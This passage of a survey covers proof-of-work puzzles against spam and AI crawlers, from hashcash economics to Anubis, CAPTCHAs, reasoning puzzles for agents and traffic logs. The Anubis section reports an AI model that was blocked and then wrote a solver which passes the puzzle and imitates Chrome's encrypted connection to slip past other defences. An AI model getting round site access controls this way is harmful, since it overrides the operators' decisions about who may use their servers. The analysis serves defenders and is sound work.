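| Buys machines, earns 0.1 cents an email, no wage | 1,000 | 86.4 | 4 |
| Hijacks a million machines, spam held to 1% | 250 | 346 | 4 |

Some customers send far more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 of the UK provider's customers and found that 1.56% sent more than four times the average of 60 emails, and 0.62% sent more than eight times the average. Some of these were probably mailing lists, which the scheme would exempt.

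The hourly figures were worse, because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all day and night, while many people switch on their computer shortly before they write. Spread over 24 hours, a limit of 2,000 a day is 83 an hour, which would have affected 5% of customers. A limit of 250 a day is about 11 an hour, which would have affected 13%. The figure of 83 makes no allowance for slow machines, so 5% is probably too low.

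Some of these people could still have sent all their email. Someone who wrote 20 emails in an hour, at 346 seconds of computing each, could leave the computer running, and the last one would go out nearly two hours later. Some people would put up with that, but a business that needs to confirm orders probably wouldn't.

The economic half of the calculation depends heavily on the price of spam, for which there was little evidence. It also can't predict how much spam would remain, because a charge drives out the least profitable kinds first. But the result doesn't depend on getting every number right, because Laurie and Clayton wanted legitimate senders and spammers to be many orders of magnitude apart and found a factor of only 4 or 8. Memory-bound puzzles don't change this, because the factor of 8 already assumes them. *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (Clayton, 2018), a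 post to a cryptography mailing list, makes the simpler argument that spammers have more computers than the people they annoy.

### Charging some senders more than others

Back (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that the calculation assumed proof-of-work for every email, when a scheme could require it only for the first message to a new recipient. Much email is between people who already know each other, so senders could do more work for each of the remaining messages. Back had no figures for how much work this would save. The recipient would also have to do something, such as reply, before the sender's later messages became exempt, because otherwise a spammer could do the work once for each recipient and then send them unlimited messages.

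Online shops remained a problem because they send a lot of email to new customers. Back expected spam to become better targeted rather than disappear. People still get plenty of paper junk mail, even though it costs far more to send.

*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) makes the puzzle's difficulty depend on the sender's record. A sender in good standing solves a 10-second puzzle for each email. If a filter flags one as spam, each of the next 14 emails requires a 350-second puzzle, and any further spam restarts the count. Newcomers must solve the longer puzzle until they have sent enough clean email.

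Liu and Camp simulated a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers had to compute for an average of 349 seconds per email, and legitimate senders for 52 seconds. Liu and Camp took their assumptions about email use from the uncorrected version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, including an average of 75 emails a day instead of 60. At 52 seconds each, 75 emails would take 65 minutes of computing a day, which a home computer could handle.

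Both averages follow from the 14-email penalty. One false alarm raises the work required for each of the next 14 emails, so a 1% error rate means that about 13% of legitimate emails require the extra work. A spammer rarely returns to the lower level of work, because the filter would have to miss 14 spam emails in a row. Even if it caught only 30% of spam, the chance of that would be under 1%.

Under the scheme, newcomers would need 82 minutes of computing to send their first 14 emails. Liu defends this burden in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* by citing an industry estimate that over 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. Mail servers would have to share their records, since otherwise every server would treat an honest sender as a newcomer. A hijacked machine would start with its owner's good reputation, at least until the filter caught it. And 350 seconds of computing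 per email would be enough only if spammers had no more than about a million machines, as Laurie and Clayton assumed. According to Clayton, nobody had implemented the idea by 2018.

Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* uses a spam filter instead of reputations to judge each message. Suspected spam requires an hour's work and other messages require none. If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, legitimate email takes an average of 3.6 seconds of work and spam takes almost an hour, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio falls to about 20 to 1. The advantage over blocking suspected spam is that a mistake only delays a legitimate message, so the operator can challenge messages that are just 5% likely to be spam.

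If each spam email takes an hour of computing, one machine can send 24 a day. Gardner-Stephen calculates that ten million hijacked machines could send 24 million a day, but the correct figure is 240 million. That is still close to Laurie and Clayton's target of 1%, even with ten times as many hijacked machines as they assumed.

The weakness is that senders don't have to solve a puzzle for spam that gets past the filter, so spammers would rewrite their messages until they passed. Gardner-Stephen suggests blocking senders who repeatedly decline the puzzle, but admits that a well-organised spammer could make each attempt from a different address.

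These schemes create more headroom than a uniform charge, but they need a record of the sender or a judgement about the message. An operator with either could also use an ordinary rate limit, set lower for suspicious senders.

### What a puzzle can prove about identity

A record of past behaviour is useful only if a sender with a bad record can't easily start again under a new identity. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that puzzles do little to prevent this in systems where no authority vouches for the participants. In such systems, two strangers can show that they are different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

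If the puzzle is easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in time, a party with ρ times that participant's computing power can solve ρ puzzles in the same time and so pass as ρ participants. In the hashcash tests, one fast workstation could pass as 43 set-top boxes.

Even this limit holds only if everyone solves their puzzles at the same time. If a service tests newcomers one at a time, as websites do when visitors arrive, a single computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect an identity for each, with no limit on the total. With a 10-second puzzle, one machine could collect 8,640 identities a day. If each came with a full bucket of 100 permits, the machine could make 864,000 requests, each requiring a tenth of a second of computing.

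Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones doesn't help either. An attacker with enough accepted identities to provide the required number of vouches can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Douceur concluded that a large system can't prevent Sybil attacks without some authority that certifies identities. The authority may be indirect, such as the bodies that allocate IP addresses. Let's Encrypt based its first limit on registered domains, which work in the same way because a registrar has to sell each one.

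### Raising the price during an attack

Many researchers took Douceur's result to mean that proof-of-work was useless against Sybil attacks. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains their reasoning. Honest participants must constantly use up some fixed fraction of the resources the attacker uses, while the attacker can save its resources for one attempt. The honest participants soon use up resources worth more than what they are protecting. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) also considers it a serious drawback that such defences use resources constantly, even when nobody is attacking.

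Some later work, much of it by Jared Saia, Maxwell Young and their co-authors, shows that the fraction doesn't have to be fixed. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) considers a server under a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods it with requests to keep others out. Each request takes the server one unit of work, and the server can demand a fee, such as the solution to a puzzle, before it does that work.

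The pricing rule works in rounds. The first request in a round requires 1 unit of computing, the second requires 2, the third requires 3 and so on. A new round starts when the server estimates that one request from an honest client has arrived.

Suppose an attacker spends a million units, spread evenly over 100 rounds, and one honest request arrives in each round. The attacker can send 141 requests per round, since the charges 1 + 2 + … + 141 add up to about 10,000. The honest client then spends 142 units on its request. The server spends another 142 units serving all 142 requests, so the server and its honest clients spend 284 units per round. Over 100 rounds they spend 28,400, less than 3% of what the attacker spends. If the attacker spends four times as much, their spending only doubles. At a flat charge of one unit per request, the attacker could have sent a million requests, and the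 server would have spent a million units serving them.

In general, if the attacker spends B while g honest requests arrive, the defenders' total cost is at most a constant multiple of

√(B(g + 1)) + (g + 1)

provided that the server's estimates are accurate to within a constant factor. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that no pricing rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In earlier puzzle defences, by contrast, honest clients had to match the attacker's spending. A filter that stops 99.9% of an attack doesn't escape this problem, because the cost of the remaining 0.1% still grows in proportion to the attack.

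The guarantee requires the server to estimate how many honest requests arrived in any past period, though it doesn't need to know which ones were honest. If its estimates can be off by a factor of 2, the main term of the bound grows by a factor of nearly 6, and if they can be off by a factor of 10, by more than 300. The simple rule also assumes that messages arrive instantly. With delays, the required work can rise while a client is still solving the last puzzle. Chakraborty and colleagues handle this by changing the required work only in powers of two and having clients double the work they offer after each refusal. The bound is then nearly as good, as long as few honest requests arrive during a single delay.

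Similar results exist for defenses against fake identities. *ToGCom* (2020) describes an earlier algorithm, GMCom, under which the resources honest participants use also grow with the square root of those the attacker uses. In simulations of four networks, *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) found resource use very close to that prediction once attacks were large. But GMCom works only if the rate at which honest participants join is known, and it assumes a fixed minimum time between their arrivals, which doesn't hold for visitors to a website.

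The larger problem for deterrence is that these theorems are about total costs. In the example, the honest client did 142 units of work for one request, while the attacker averaged 71 per request. A round ends when the honest request arrives, so with perfect estimates that request always requires the most work. If ordinary visitors won't do 142 units of work, they leave, and an attacker who wanted to keep them out has succeeded. The model also treats the attacker's work as a pure loss, whereas a crawler gets pages in return.

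### When a charge deters

A charge deters an abuser if each action costs the abuser more than it is worth to them, and it spares ordinary users if each action costs them less than it is worth to them. Suppose the charge is a puzzle that takes t seconds. An action is worth v to the abuser, whose computing costs c per second. It is worth u to an ordinary user, for whom each second of computing or waiting costs w. Then the puzzle has to satisfy

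v/c < t < u/w

If v/c is larger than u/w, no puzzle difficulty works. A slower machine narrows the range of workable difficulties further, because it takes more than t seconds to solve the same puzzle.

In Laurie and Clayton's example, a machine costs a dollar a day, so computing time costs about 0.0012 cents per second. If an email earns the spammer 0.1 cents, the puzzle has to take at least 86 seconds to cancel those earnings. An ordinary user sending 60 emails a day would then need 86 minutes of computing, or nearly six hours on a machine four times slower. Some people would accept this if the computer did the work in the background, and others would make phone calls instead.

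For an attacker who hijacks machines, c is close to zero, so no puzzle makes an action unprofitable. The puzzle can still limit how many actions each machine performs, and the operator has to judge it by its headroom rather than by profitability. For attackers who rent hijacked machines from other attackers, c is the rent.

Cheaper computing lowers c for everyone who pays for it, so the puzzle has to take longer to impose the same cost, but people haven't become more willing to wait. Abadi and colleagues estimated that imposing a cost of one cent already took at least several minutes of computing and might soon take half an hour.

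The range is widest when ordinary users act rarely and care about each action, while abusers need many actions that are each worth little. Opening an account fits this well, since most people would wait a few minutes for something they do once, and a spammer who wants 10,000 accounts would need weeks of computing. Reading web pages fits poorly, because even with a one-second puzzle on every page, copying a site of 1.5 million pages would take about 17 days of computing and cost $17 at a dollar a day.

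## Controlled tests of challenges set to crawlers and agents

Many sites now use puzzles to protect their web pages, even though they are a poor way to do so by that arithmetic. A common choice is Anubis, a free program by Xe Iaso, who told Bressers (2026) that it began as a way to stop Amazon's crawler from knocking Iaso's code server offline. UNESCO has since put it on one of its sites. Anyone can read Anubis's code, so programmers have been able to measure how much work it takes to get past it.

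### How Anubis works

Anubis runs on the site's server and receives each request before the site does. As Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, it first checks the User-Agent, the line that identifies the client's software. In the original version, any client whose User-Agent lacked the word "Mozilla" passed without a challenge. Browsers include that word for historical reasons, and so do nearly all AI crawlers, because they pose as browsers. A crawler could avoid the challenge by leaving the word out, but then the operator could easily tell that it was a program.

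A client that does claim to be a browser needs a signed cookie. If it has none, Anubis sends it a page containing a challenge text and a script. The script solves a puzzle like hashcash's, searching for an input whose SHA-256 hash starts with a required number of zero bits. Anubis then issues the cookie, which the browser sends with every later request. The cookie lasts a week by default, so even a daily reader should see the puzzle only about once a week.

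Anubis counts the zeros in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so raising the difficulty by one makes the puzzle 16 times harder. The default was 5 at first and later 4. A difficulty of 4 takes about 65,000 tries on average.

Anubis now does more than set puzzles. According to documentation on Mintlify, operators can write rules that add to a client's suspicion score based on its headers, the page it requests or the network it comes from, and the score determines how the request is handled. *What Anubis actually does* (2026), a reading of the source code, also describes a trap that sends suspected crawlers pages of computer-generated nonsense. Anubis counts visits to the trap from each block of 256 neighbouring addresses and flags the block when the count reaches 25. It also delays each response by the square of the count in milliseconds, up to one second, so the 10th visit is delayed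 by a tenth of a second and every visit from the 32nd onwards by a full second.

These challenges block some people and some useful crawlers. Iaso acknowledges that Anubis locks out anyone who uses a text-only browser or turns off JavaScript, and the project page, Techaro's *Anubis*, warns that it may block the Internet Archive. Iaso later made an exception for the Archive. A bug that was harder to foresee affected some phones. To keep phones from overheating, the script uses half of the device's processor cores, but some phones, such as the Pixel 8 Pro, have nine. Half of nine isn't a whole number, so these phones sent back answers such as 15.5, which the server rejected.

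### What a pass costs a crawler

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, ran into Anubis when trying to read the Linux kernel's mailing list without a desktop browser. In *Anubis* (August 2025), Ormandy then calculated how long a crawler would need to get into every site that used the program. The smallest machine on Google's cloud, which is free, could compute about 2^21 hashes a second. A puzzle at the default difficulty takes about 2^16 hashes, so the machine could solve 32 puzzles a second. Ormandy had no count of the sites using Anubis, so he substituted the 11,508 stars that users had given the project on GitHub, a code-hosting service. At that rate, the machine could get week-long passes to 11,508 sites in six minutes.

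The number of stars is a rough estimate of the number of sites, but the conclusion would hold even with a hundred times as many sites, because the free machine would then need ten hours a week.

Ormandy also solved a real puzzle, which took 47,224 tries and less than a fiftieth of a second, and got a working pass. The next day, the same answer produced a second pass. Ormandy reported the flaw, and a fix followed within minutes. Each challenge now works only once and expires after half an hour.

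The calculation assumes that a crawler needs one pass per site. If Anubis ties each pass to an IP address, as one programmer says in an online discussion, a crawler that spreads its requests over many addresses needs a pass for each. Passes for a million addresses at one site would still take the free machine under nine hours. That is only about a thirtieth of a second of computing per address, on top of whatever the address itself costs.

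By July 2026, an AI model could write a program to get past Anubis, which had previously taken a programmer. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) describes asking a model to read a discussion on the same mailing list. When Anubis blocked it, the model wrote a program that solves the puzzle directly and opens a real browser if that fails. The program also copies the way Chrome sets up an encrypted connection, which gets it past some other defences.

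Zakaria estimates that at difficulty 4 such a program needs 1.3 milliseconds per puzzle, while a browser's script needs 130 milliseconds. People wait 1 to 5 seconds because the page also has to load and then reload. On these figures, the puzzle is a small part of the wait, and making it easier would hardly shorten it. If people worldwide pass 10 million challenges a day at two seconds each, they spend a combined 230 years or so waiting every year, though nobody knows the real number of challenges.

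Higher difficulties increase the wait much more. A programmer called semiquaver found that a puzzle on a site using difficulty 6 took an iPhone 17 about three minutes. After ten minutes' work with an AI coding tool, semiquaver had the same phone computing hashes 2,000 times faster, which should cut the average puzzle to under a tenth of a second. In the replies, one person reported waiting 8 seconds on a three-year-old laptop. Another waited eight and a half minutes on an iPhone 12, then learned that the browser wasn't accepting cookies and that the puzzle had to start again.

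In the hashcash tests of 2003, the fastest machine was 43 times as fast as the slowest. Here, changing only the software made a 2,000-fold difference on a single phone. A crawler's operator can choose the software, but a visitor has to run whatever script the site sends.

### Processor time against waiting time

Ormandy and Zakaria make the same objection, that puzzles take only cheap processor time from crawlers but make people wait. At the speed Ormandy measured, a machine that costs a dollar a day, as in Laurie and Clayton's example, could solve a million puzzles for 36 cents at difficulty 4 and $93 at difficulty 6. A crawler can also load pages from a thousand other sites while it works on one puzzle, as somebody pointed out in reply to semiquaver, so the delay barely slows its overall crawl, while a person who wants to read one page has to wait.

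Iaso agrees that the puzzle itself doesn't stop most crawlers. Most of them don't run JavaScript, Iaso told Bressers, so they can't get past the challenge page. Almost any barrier would have stopped them. Some crawlers do run Chrome without a visible window, but these generally don't save cookies, so they have to solve a new puzzle for every page. If Zakaria's estimate for browsers is right, that would add about $1.50 to the cost of crawling a million pages at difficulty 4.

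Running a browser for every page also takes far more computing than downloading the text. In *My responses to The Register*, Iaso argues that Anubis raises a crawler's costs mainly by forcing it to run a browser, and that this works even with proof-of-work switched off. Zakaria's solver undermines this argument because it gets a pass without starting a browser and can reuse that pass until it expires.

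On Iaso's account, Anubis mostly tests whether an operator has adapted their crawler. An operator only has to do that once, and with AI coding tools it takes minutes. But Ormandy, Zakaria and semiquaver each wanted to get into a particular site, so their tests can't show how many crawler operators will make the effort. Someone collecting text from the whole web may not notice that a few thousand sites are missing. Some operators have evidently noticed, since Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the site that hosts the Linux kernel's code, reports that bots now solve challenges at difficulty 5.

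One reply to semiquaver says this wouldn't necessarily make Anubis a failure. Anubis is meant to stop careless crawlers from overloading small sites, and an operator who bothers to add a solver might also stop the crawler from repeatedly fetching the same old pages. That seems plausible for a well-run company, but an operator who has an AI tool write the solver may never look at how the crawler behaves.

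Ryabitsev-Prime also says that only extremely patient people can use the site at difficulty 6. Because bots can solve difficulty 5, there may be no setting that stops them without driving readers away. Each level takes on average 16 times as much work as the one before, which makes a suitable setting harder to find, since it might lie between 5 and 6.

A new kind of puzzle that Iaso announced in September 2026 has steps of two instead. It uses argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory, which should make graphics chips much less useful for solving it, as Iaso explains in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*. Operators have to turn the puzzle on themselves. It runs as WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled code at close to the speed of an ordinary program, so it should also narrow the gap that semiquaver found. However, some people disable WebAssembly, and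 Iaso worries in *I hate compilers* about locking them out.

Even a puzzle that took every machine the same time would keep people waiting. An operator can avoid most of that by setting puzzles only when the server is busy. Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses, has a defence of this kind for onion services, the sites inside the network. These sites can't limit visitors by address, so they demand proof-of-work, and the difficulty rises with the load. *Onions Got Puzzled*, a paper from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, describes attacks on this adjustment. An attacker who can drive the difficulty up doesn't need to overload the site, because the puzzles will keep ordinary visitors out. The pricing rule of Chakraborty and colleagues has a similar weakness.

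### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs make visitors spend effort on tasks such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures. Attackers can hire people to do this for as little as $0.50 per 1,000 solutions, according to *NGCAPTCHA* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They can also use software. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) cites specialised programs that scored over 83% on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 and up to 94% on tasks such as recognising street signs. An attacker can try again after a failure, so at 83% each success takes 1.2 attempts on average.

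Some new designs still defeated general-purpose models in tests. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, drew random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits as pictures made of keyboard characters. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, read any of the 500 samples correctly. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, averaging 55% similarity to the correct answers when it saw the samples as images. But Chong only asked the models to read the strings. The samples used just over 50 fonts from a public software library, so an agent that can write code could presumably identify each character by comparing it with those fonts.

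Ding and colleagues combine a CAPTCHA with proof-of-work. The browser works on a puzzle for a second or two before it receives six pictures, some containing optical illusions, and the visitor picks out the right ones. All ten human testers succeeded at the first attempt, while GPT-5.1 and two older models never did. The proof-of-work contributes less than Ding and colleagues claim. At their default difficulty, which is the same as Anubis's, 100,000 puzzles would take 6.6 billion hashes, which Ormandy's free machine could compute in 52 minutes. They estimate about 10^11 hashes and several days of computing. Human workers would charge about $50 to solve 100,000 ordinary CAPTCHAs, and the proof-of-work would add about 4 cents.

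### Puzzles for language models

Kumar and colleagues base their approach on the language model, the one part that all AI agents share. If a puzzle requires the model to reason at length, the agent's operator has to pay for the tokens, and a faster hashing program won't reduce that cost.

They set four criteria for such a puzzle:

1. **Asymmetry:** it must be cheap to make and check but expensive to solve.
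2. **Scalability:** a site must be able to produce billions of different puzzles without people writing them.
3. **Robustness:** agents shouldn't be able to get round it with a web search, memorised answers, a specialised solver or cheap human labour, and it shouldn't open new ways to attack the server.
4. **Compatibility:** the site must be able to adjust the difficulty so that legitimate agents can pass, including those that handle only text or run on small models.

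Ordinary proof-of-work fails the robustness criterion because attackers can use graphics chips or hijacked machines, and it fails the compatibility criterion because some agents can't run the software. Coding problems are risky to check, since the server may have to run a stranger's code. Advanced science questions take experts to write, and one well-known set needed nearly 1,000 experts.

Their own puzzles are based on the rebus, in which the answers to several clues combine to make a word. For example, a road vehicle followed by an animal kept at home gives "carpet". The generator starts with a random word and a subject area and produces a text puzzle that takes general knowledge and several steps of reasoning to solve. The site can check a response by comparing it with the original word. It makes the puzzles in advance so visitors don't have to wait.

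Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. o3-mini, a fairly small model, could write puzzles that slowed down much larger models, including o3 and Claude 3.7. On a test website, an agent called Browser Use solved every puzzle in 2 to 5 minutes. An agent that connected through a tool server, an interface built for AI models, got through in 17 seconds. People took 11 minutes and solved only some of the puzzles.

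A site therefore couldn't put these puzzles in front of pages that people read. They might suit an entrance for agents only, but even there a ratio of 9.2 is small. By comparison, Anubis's server computes one hash to check an answer that took about 65,000 hashes to find. An attacker could request many reasoning puzzles without solving any, and producing each one would take the site about a ninth of the resources the attacker would need to solve it. The site could reuse puzzles, but then agents could store the answers.

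The ratio also comes from models released in early 2025. If every model gets cheaper at the same rate, the ratio stays at 9.2, but an agent pays less to get in. If newer models also solve the puzzles with less reasoning, the ratio falls, and a tenfold saving would leave the site paying more than the agents. A site could also use a newer model to write harder puzzles. That would still slow the best agents but shut out the small ones, which the fourth criterion is supposed to protect.

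Xu and Li instead set puzzles to help a site admit agents, which have to pay for inference, and keep out plain scripts. Their proof-of-agentness is evidence that a language model was used in the interaction to interpret information, choose an action or write a response.

To make a challenge, the server picks a story template, fills in random names and numbers, and asks a question about the result. It computes the answer from the values it chose, while the client has to work it out from the text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of 100 such challenges correctly and used an average of 1,647 model tokens on each.

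The templates have to stay secret, because anyone who knows them can write a script that picks out the values and computes the answer. Xu and Li recommend replacing them regularly, since an attacker who sees enough challenges could work them out. A script could also send only the challenge to a paid model and do everything else itself. The cost per request falls as each answer allows more requests, so Xu and Li want each permission to expire and to cover a limited number of uses.

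The table compares what a million challenges would cost someone trying to pass them. The estimates use a computing cost of a dollar a day, at Ormandy's speed, and an assumed price of a dollar per million model tokens.

| Challenge | Cost of a million | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anubis, difficulty 4 | $0.36 | wait 1 to 5 seconds |
| Anubis, difficulty 5 | $5.80 | wait 5 to 15 seconds |
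| Anubis, difficulty 6 | $93 | wait from 8 seconds to over 8 minutes |
| CAPTCHA, solved by human workers | $500 | spend 10 seconds or more solving it |
| Proof-of-agentness | about $1,650 | nothing, as it is for agents |

A challenge that needs a language model costs thousands of times more to solve than Anubis's default puzzle. But this comparison is based on an assumed token price, and a crawler could use the cheapest model that gets the answers right.

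### Recognising agents without a puzzle

A site can set visitors a challenge or try to identify them from the traces they leave. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested both approaches between January and May 2026. They built nine websites, each with a different defence or combination of defences, and sent 12 programs to visit them, from simple downloaders to six AI web agents. The defences included Anubis, two CAPTCHA systems and Cloudflare's free tools. To succeed, an agent had to fill in a form and return a code newly generated by the page, which showed that it had reached the live page.

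Some of the agents got past every defence, including the combinations. But Fayolle and colleagues could tell all six agents apart from people, and from each other, by fingerprints collected at three levels. When a client opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list and its order vary between programs. The headers of its web requests also vary. Finally, a script on the page can read browser details such as fonts, plugins and screen size.

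Disguises often made agents easier to recognise. When a program claims to be an ordinary browser on a home computer, a single wrong detail, such as a missing plugin or an unusual set of fonts, can expose it. This is good evidence about the agent versions that Fayolle and colleagues tested. But their examples of human visitors came from their own machines, so the study is weaker evidence of how often a site would mistake an unusual human visitor for an agent.

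Xu and Li also studied behaviour, recording 720 visits to a shopping site by twelve people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers used 40 features of each visit to sort the visitors into people, scripts and agents, with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks they hadn't seen in training. At that rate, a site with a million visits a day would misclassify 42,000 of them. The site could tolerate these errors if they only led to an extra puzzle, but probably not if it blocked people outright.

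Fingerprint checks don't delay visitors. To get past them, a crawler has to imitate another client, as Zakaria's program already does with Chrome's encrypted connections; more computing power doesn't help. Fingerprints are less useful as identifiers for a rate limit because they only show what software a visitor is using. A thousand customers running the same agent may look almost identical to one customer running a thousand copies.

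## What websites under heavy crawling recorded

Operators who installed Anubis in 2025 and 2026 reported that traffic fell by 60% to more than 90%, although in tests anyone with an AI coding tool could get past it within minutes. Both can be true if most crawlers never try to solve its puzzle.

### How much traffic is automated

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic on the web had overtaken human traffic for the first time. He had expected this in 2027 and said AI agents had brought it forward. NBC News (2026), in *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, put the bots' share at 57.4%. It explained that a person might look at five websites before buying something, while an AI service might look at 5,000.

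The figure covers only requests for HTML, the text of web pages, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). Browsers also fetch a page's images, scripts and fonts, which many crawlers skip, so bots make a much smaller share of all requests. *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026), a compilation of Cloudflare's data, puts that share at 30.5% for the first quarter of 2026. It also shows that bots were already making over half of page requests by then, so the crossover may have come before June. AI crawlers made up 21.8% of bot traffic, or less than 7% of the total.

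In *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, Cloudflare counts any non-human client as a bot, including search engines and other crawlers it has approved, so its bot traffic figure doesn't measure unwanted traffic. Cloudflare also sells bot detection to large customers and decides for itself which requests to count as human.

Other operators' estimates are in the same range or higher. Terrat and Nason (2026) report that bots generated over half of the traffic in summer 2025 at Érudit, a Canadian platform for scholarly journals. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that bots generated 80–95% of the traffic at an institute in Ithaca, New York, that publishes data on local water quality. The estimate is based partly on the regular timing of the requests and partly on where they came from, since few people on other continents need data on Ithaca's streams.

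Request counts can understate what bots cost a website. In April 2025, Wikimedia reported that bots made about 35% of the page views on its sites but 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to data centres near them. Crawlers also load obscure pages that only the central servers hold. On these figures, a bot's page view was more than three times as likely as a person's to be expensive. Bot traffic was growing, but human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily.

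In April 2025, the GLAM-E Lab, a research centre that studies galleries, libraries, archives and museums, surveyed people who run online collections. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) reports that 39 of 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic. Twenty-seven blamed crawlers gathering AI training data, and another seven thought bots might be contributing.

The lab sent the survey to mailing lists, and the report acknowledges that people with bot trouble were probably more likely to answer. The 43 answers therefore can't show how common the problem is. But Weinberg found that most collections don't notice bots until the bots disrupt their sites, so some of the people who didn't answer may have had bots without knowing it.

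### Traffic before and after Anubis

Duke University Libraries' *Impact of bots* reports that the library's catalogue normally receives about one request a second from people, but was receiving more than 40 a second when it stopped working. The requests came from thousands of IP addresses and were disguised as ordinary browser traffic. Some of the crawling may have been accidental, because the catalogue's practically endless links can keep a crawler going forever. The library had tried blocking addresses and adding server capacity, but the bots used too many addresses and seemed to take up whatever capacity it added. It began installing Anubis in June 2025, and its sites then responded much faster.

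Journal.fi, which hosts Finnish scholarly journals, had 60–70% less traffic after a few months with Anubis, and no visitor reported being blocked. A staff member reported this in an online discussion, *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*. The discussion opened with a summary of an article by OAPEN, a library of free academic books, which attributes 60–80% of all web requests to bots. OAPEN put Anubis in front of the library and Cloudflare in front of a related book directory, which almost eliminated the directory's "service unavailable" errors. If bots made up a similar share of Journal.fi's traffic, the 60–70% drop would be consistent with Anubis blocking most bots and few readers.

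GNOME, a project that makes free desktop software, received 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours, and 3% of them passed its proof-of-work puzzle, according to figures from one of its administrators that OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* repeats. The 97% that didn't pass includes anyone who gave up or whose browser couldn't run the script, although the article takes the figure as a sign that 97% of the traffic came from bots.

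*Anubis - Open source and amazing* (Tumbleson, 2026) gives a more detailed log from a hobby statistics site for Halo Infinite, a video game with about 2,000 players a day at the time. The site's traffic jumped from 50,000 requests a day to 2 million and then to more than 4 million. The server had to generate nearly every page anew for each request, and 90 to 120 requests a second overwhelmed it for hours. In about six hours at difficulty 4, Anubis issued 454,593 challenges and received 1,479 correct answers, roughly one for every 300. The load on the server fell to almost nothing.

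One pass covers many requests, so more requests got through than there were correct answers. The log's totals imply that clients with a pass made about 13,500 requests, or nine each. That is 3% of the requests that Anubis would otherwise have challenged, the same share as at GNOME. Solving the puzzle took 367 milliseconds on average. A purpose-built solver needs about one millisecond at this difficulty, so the passes probably went mostly to browsers, though a crawler may have been running some of those browsers.

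Anubis also refused about 52,600 requests without setting a puzzle, because they came from known AI crawlers or from cloud networks on its blocklist. It admitted about 88,000 others without a puzzle, mostly from search engines. The site was still serving requests at about eight times its old rate, and Google's search crawler made 60% of them. Some of the blocked traffic may have been an attack rather than a crawl, since thousands of the requests opened a connection and closed it almost immediately.

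A surge in traffic took down activitypub.space, a web forum, when Anubis had been off for a while. *Snapshot of the load ap.space sees from AI crawlers*, by julian, reports that page views fell thirteenfold after the administrator turned Anubis back on and adjusted its settings.

| Site | Traffic before | Result with Anubis | People wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's catalogue | over 40 requests a second at the worst, 1 normally | much faster pages | at higher risk with old browsers, or with scripts or cookies off |
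| Journal.fi | no figure | 60–70% less traffic | no reports |
| GNOME | 81,000 requests in 2.5 hours | 3% passed | some, number unknown |
| Halo statistics site | over 4 million requests a day | about 100,000 requests served in 6 hours | no figure |
| activitypub.space | surge that took the site down | 92% fewer page views | no figure |

None of these sites had a control group. Weinberg notes that bots tend to arrive in bursts, and operators usually install a defence at the height of one, so some of the traffic would have gone away anyway. Operators are also more likely to write about a defence that worked than about one that made no difference. These problems probably make the defences look more effective than they were, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold drop in traffic that began when an operator turned on Anubis.

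### Readers who leave without complaining

The logs are much weaker evidence about people. A reader who can't open an article will usually look for another one, so Journal.fi could have lost readers without receiving any reports. Duke shows blocked visitors a link to a contact form and says staff respond to most reports within five business days, which is a long wait for someone who wants to look up one book. People on Duke's own network are less likely to be blocked, and they are presumably also the most likely to complain to the library.

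In March 2026, Glade Art published *The bot situation on the internet is worse than you could imagine* and protected the article with Anubis at difficulty 8, a puzzle that takes 4.3 billion tries on average. In a discussion on another site, readers said they had given up after five seconds, 20 seconds or a minute. One reader's browser was making 794,000 tries a second and would have needed an hour and a half, and another's phone would have needed eight hours. Glade Art's owner could read these complaints only because the article had attracted a large audience on the other site.

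A large fall in traffic can also hide a small loss of readers. Suppose people make 30 of every 100 requests and bots make 70. If Anubis stops 60 of the bots' requests and 3 of the people's, traffic falls by 63%, well within Journal.fi's range. The operator would think Anubis had worked very well and not notice the missing readers.

Some funders ask journals how many visitors they have, so Journal.fi's journals now have to explain why their numbers dropped. They also can't compare their figures with those of journals that don't use Anubis. COUNTER, the standard that libraries and publishers use to measure readership, requires journals to identify bot visits, but two journals with different defences will still count different things.

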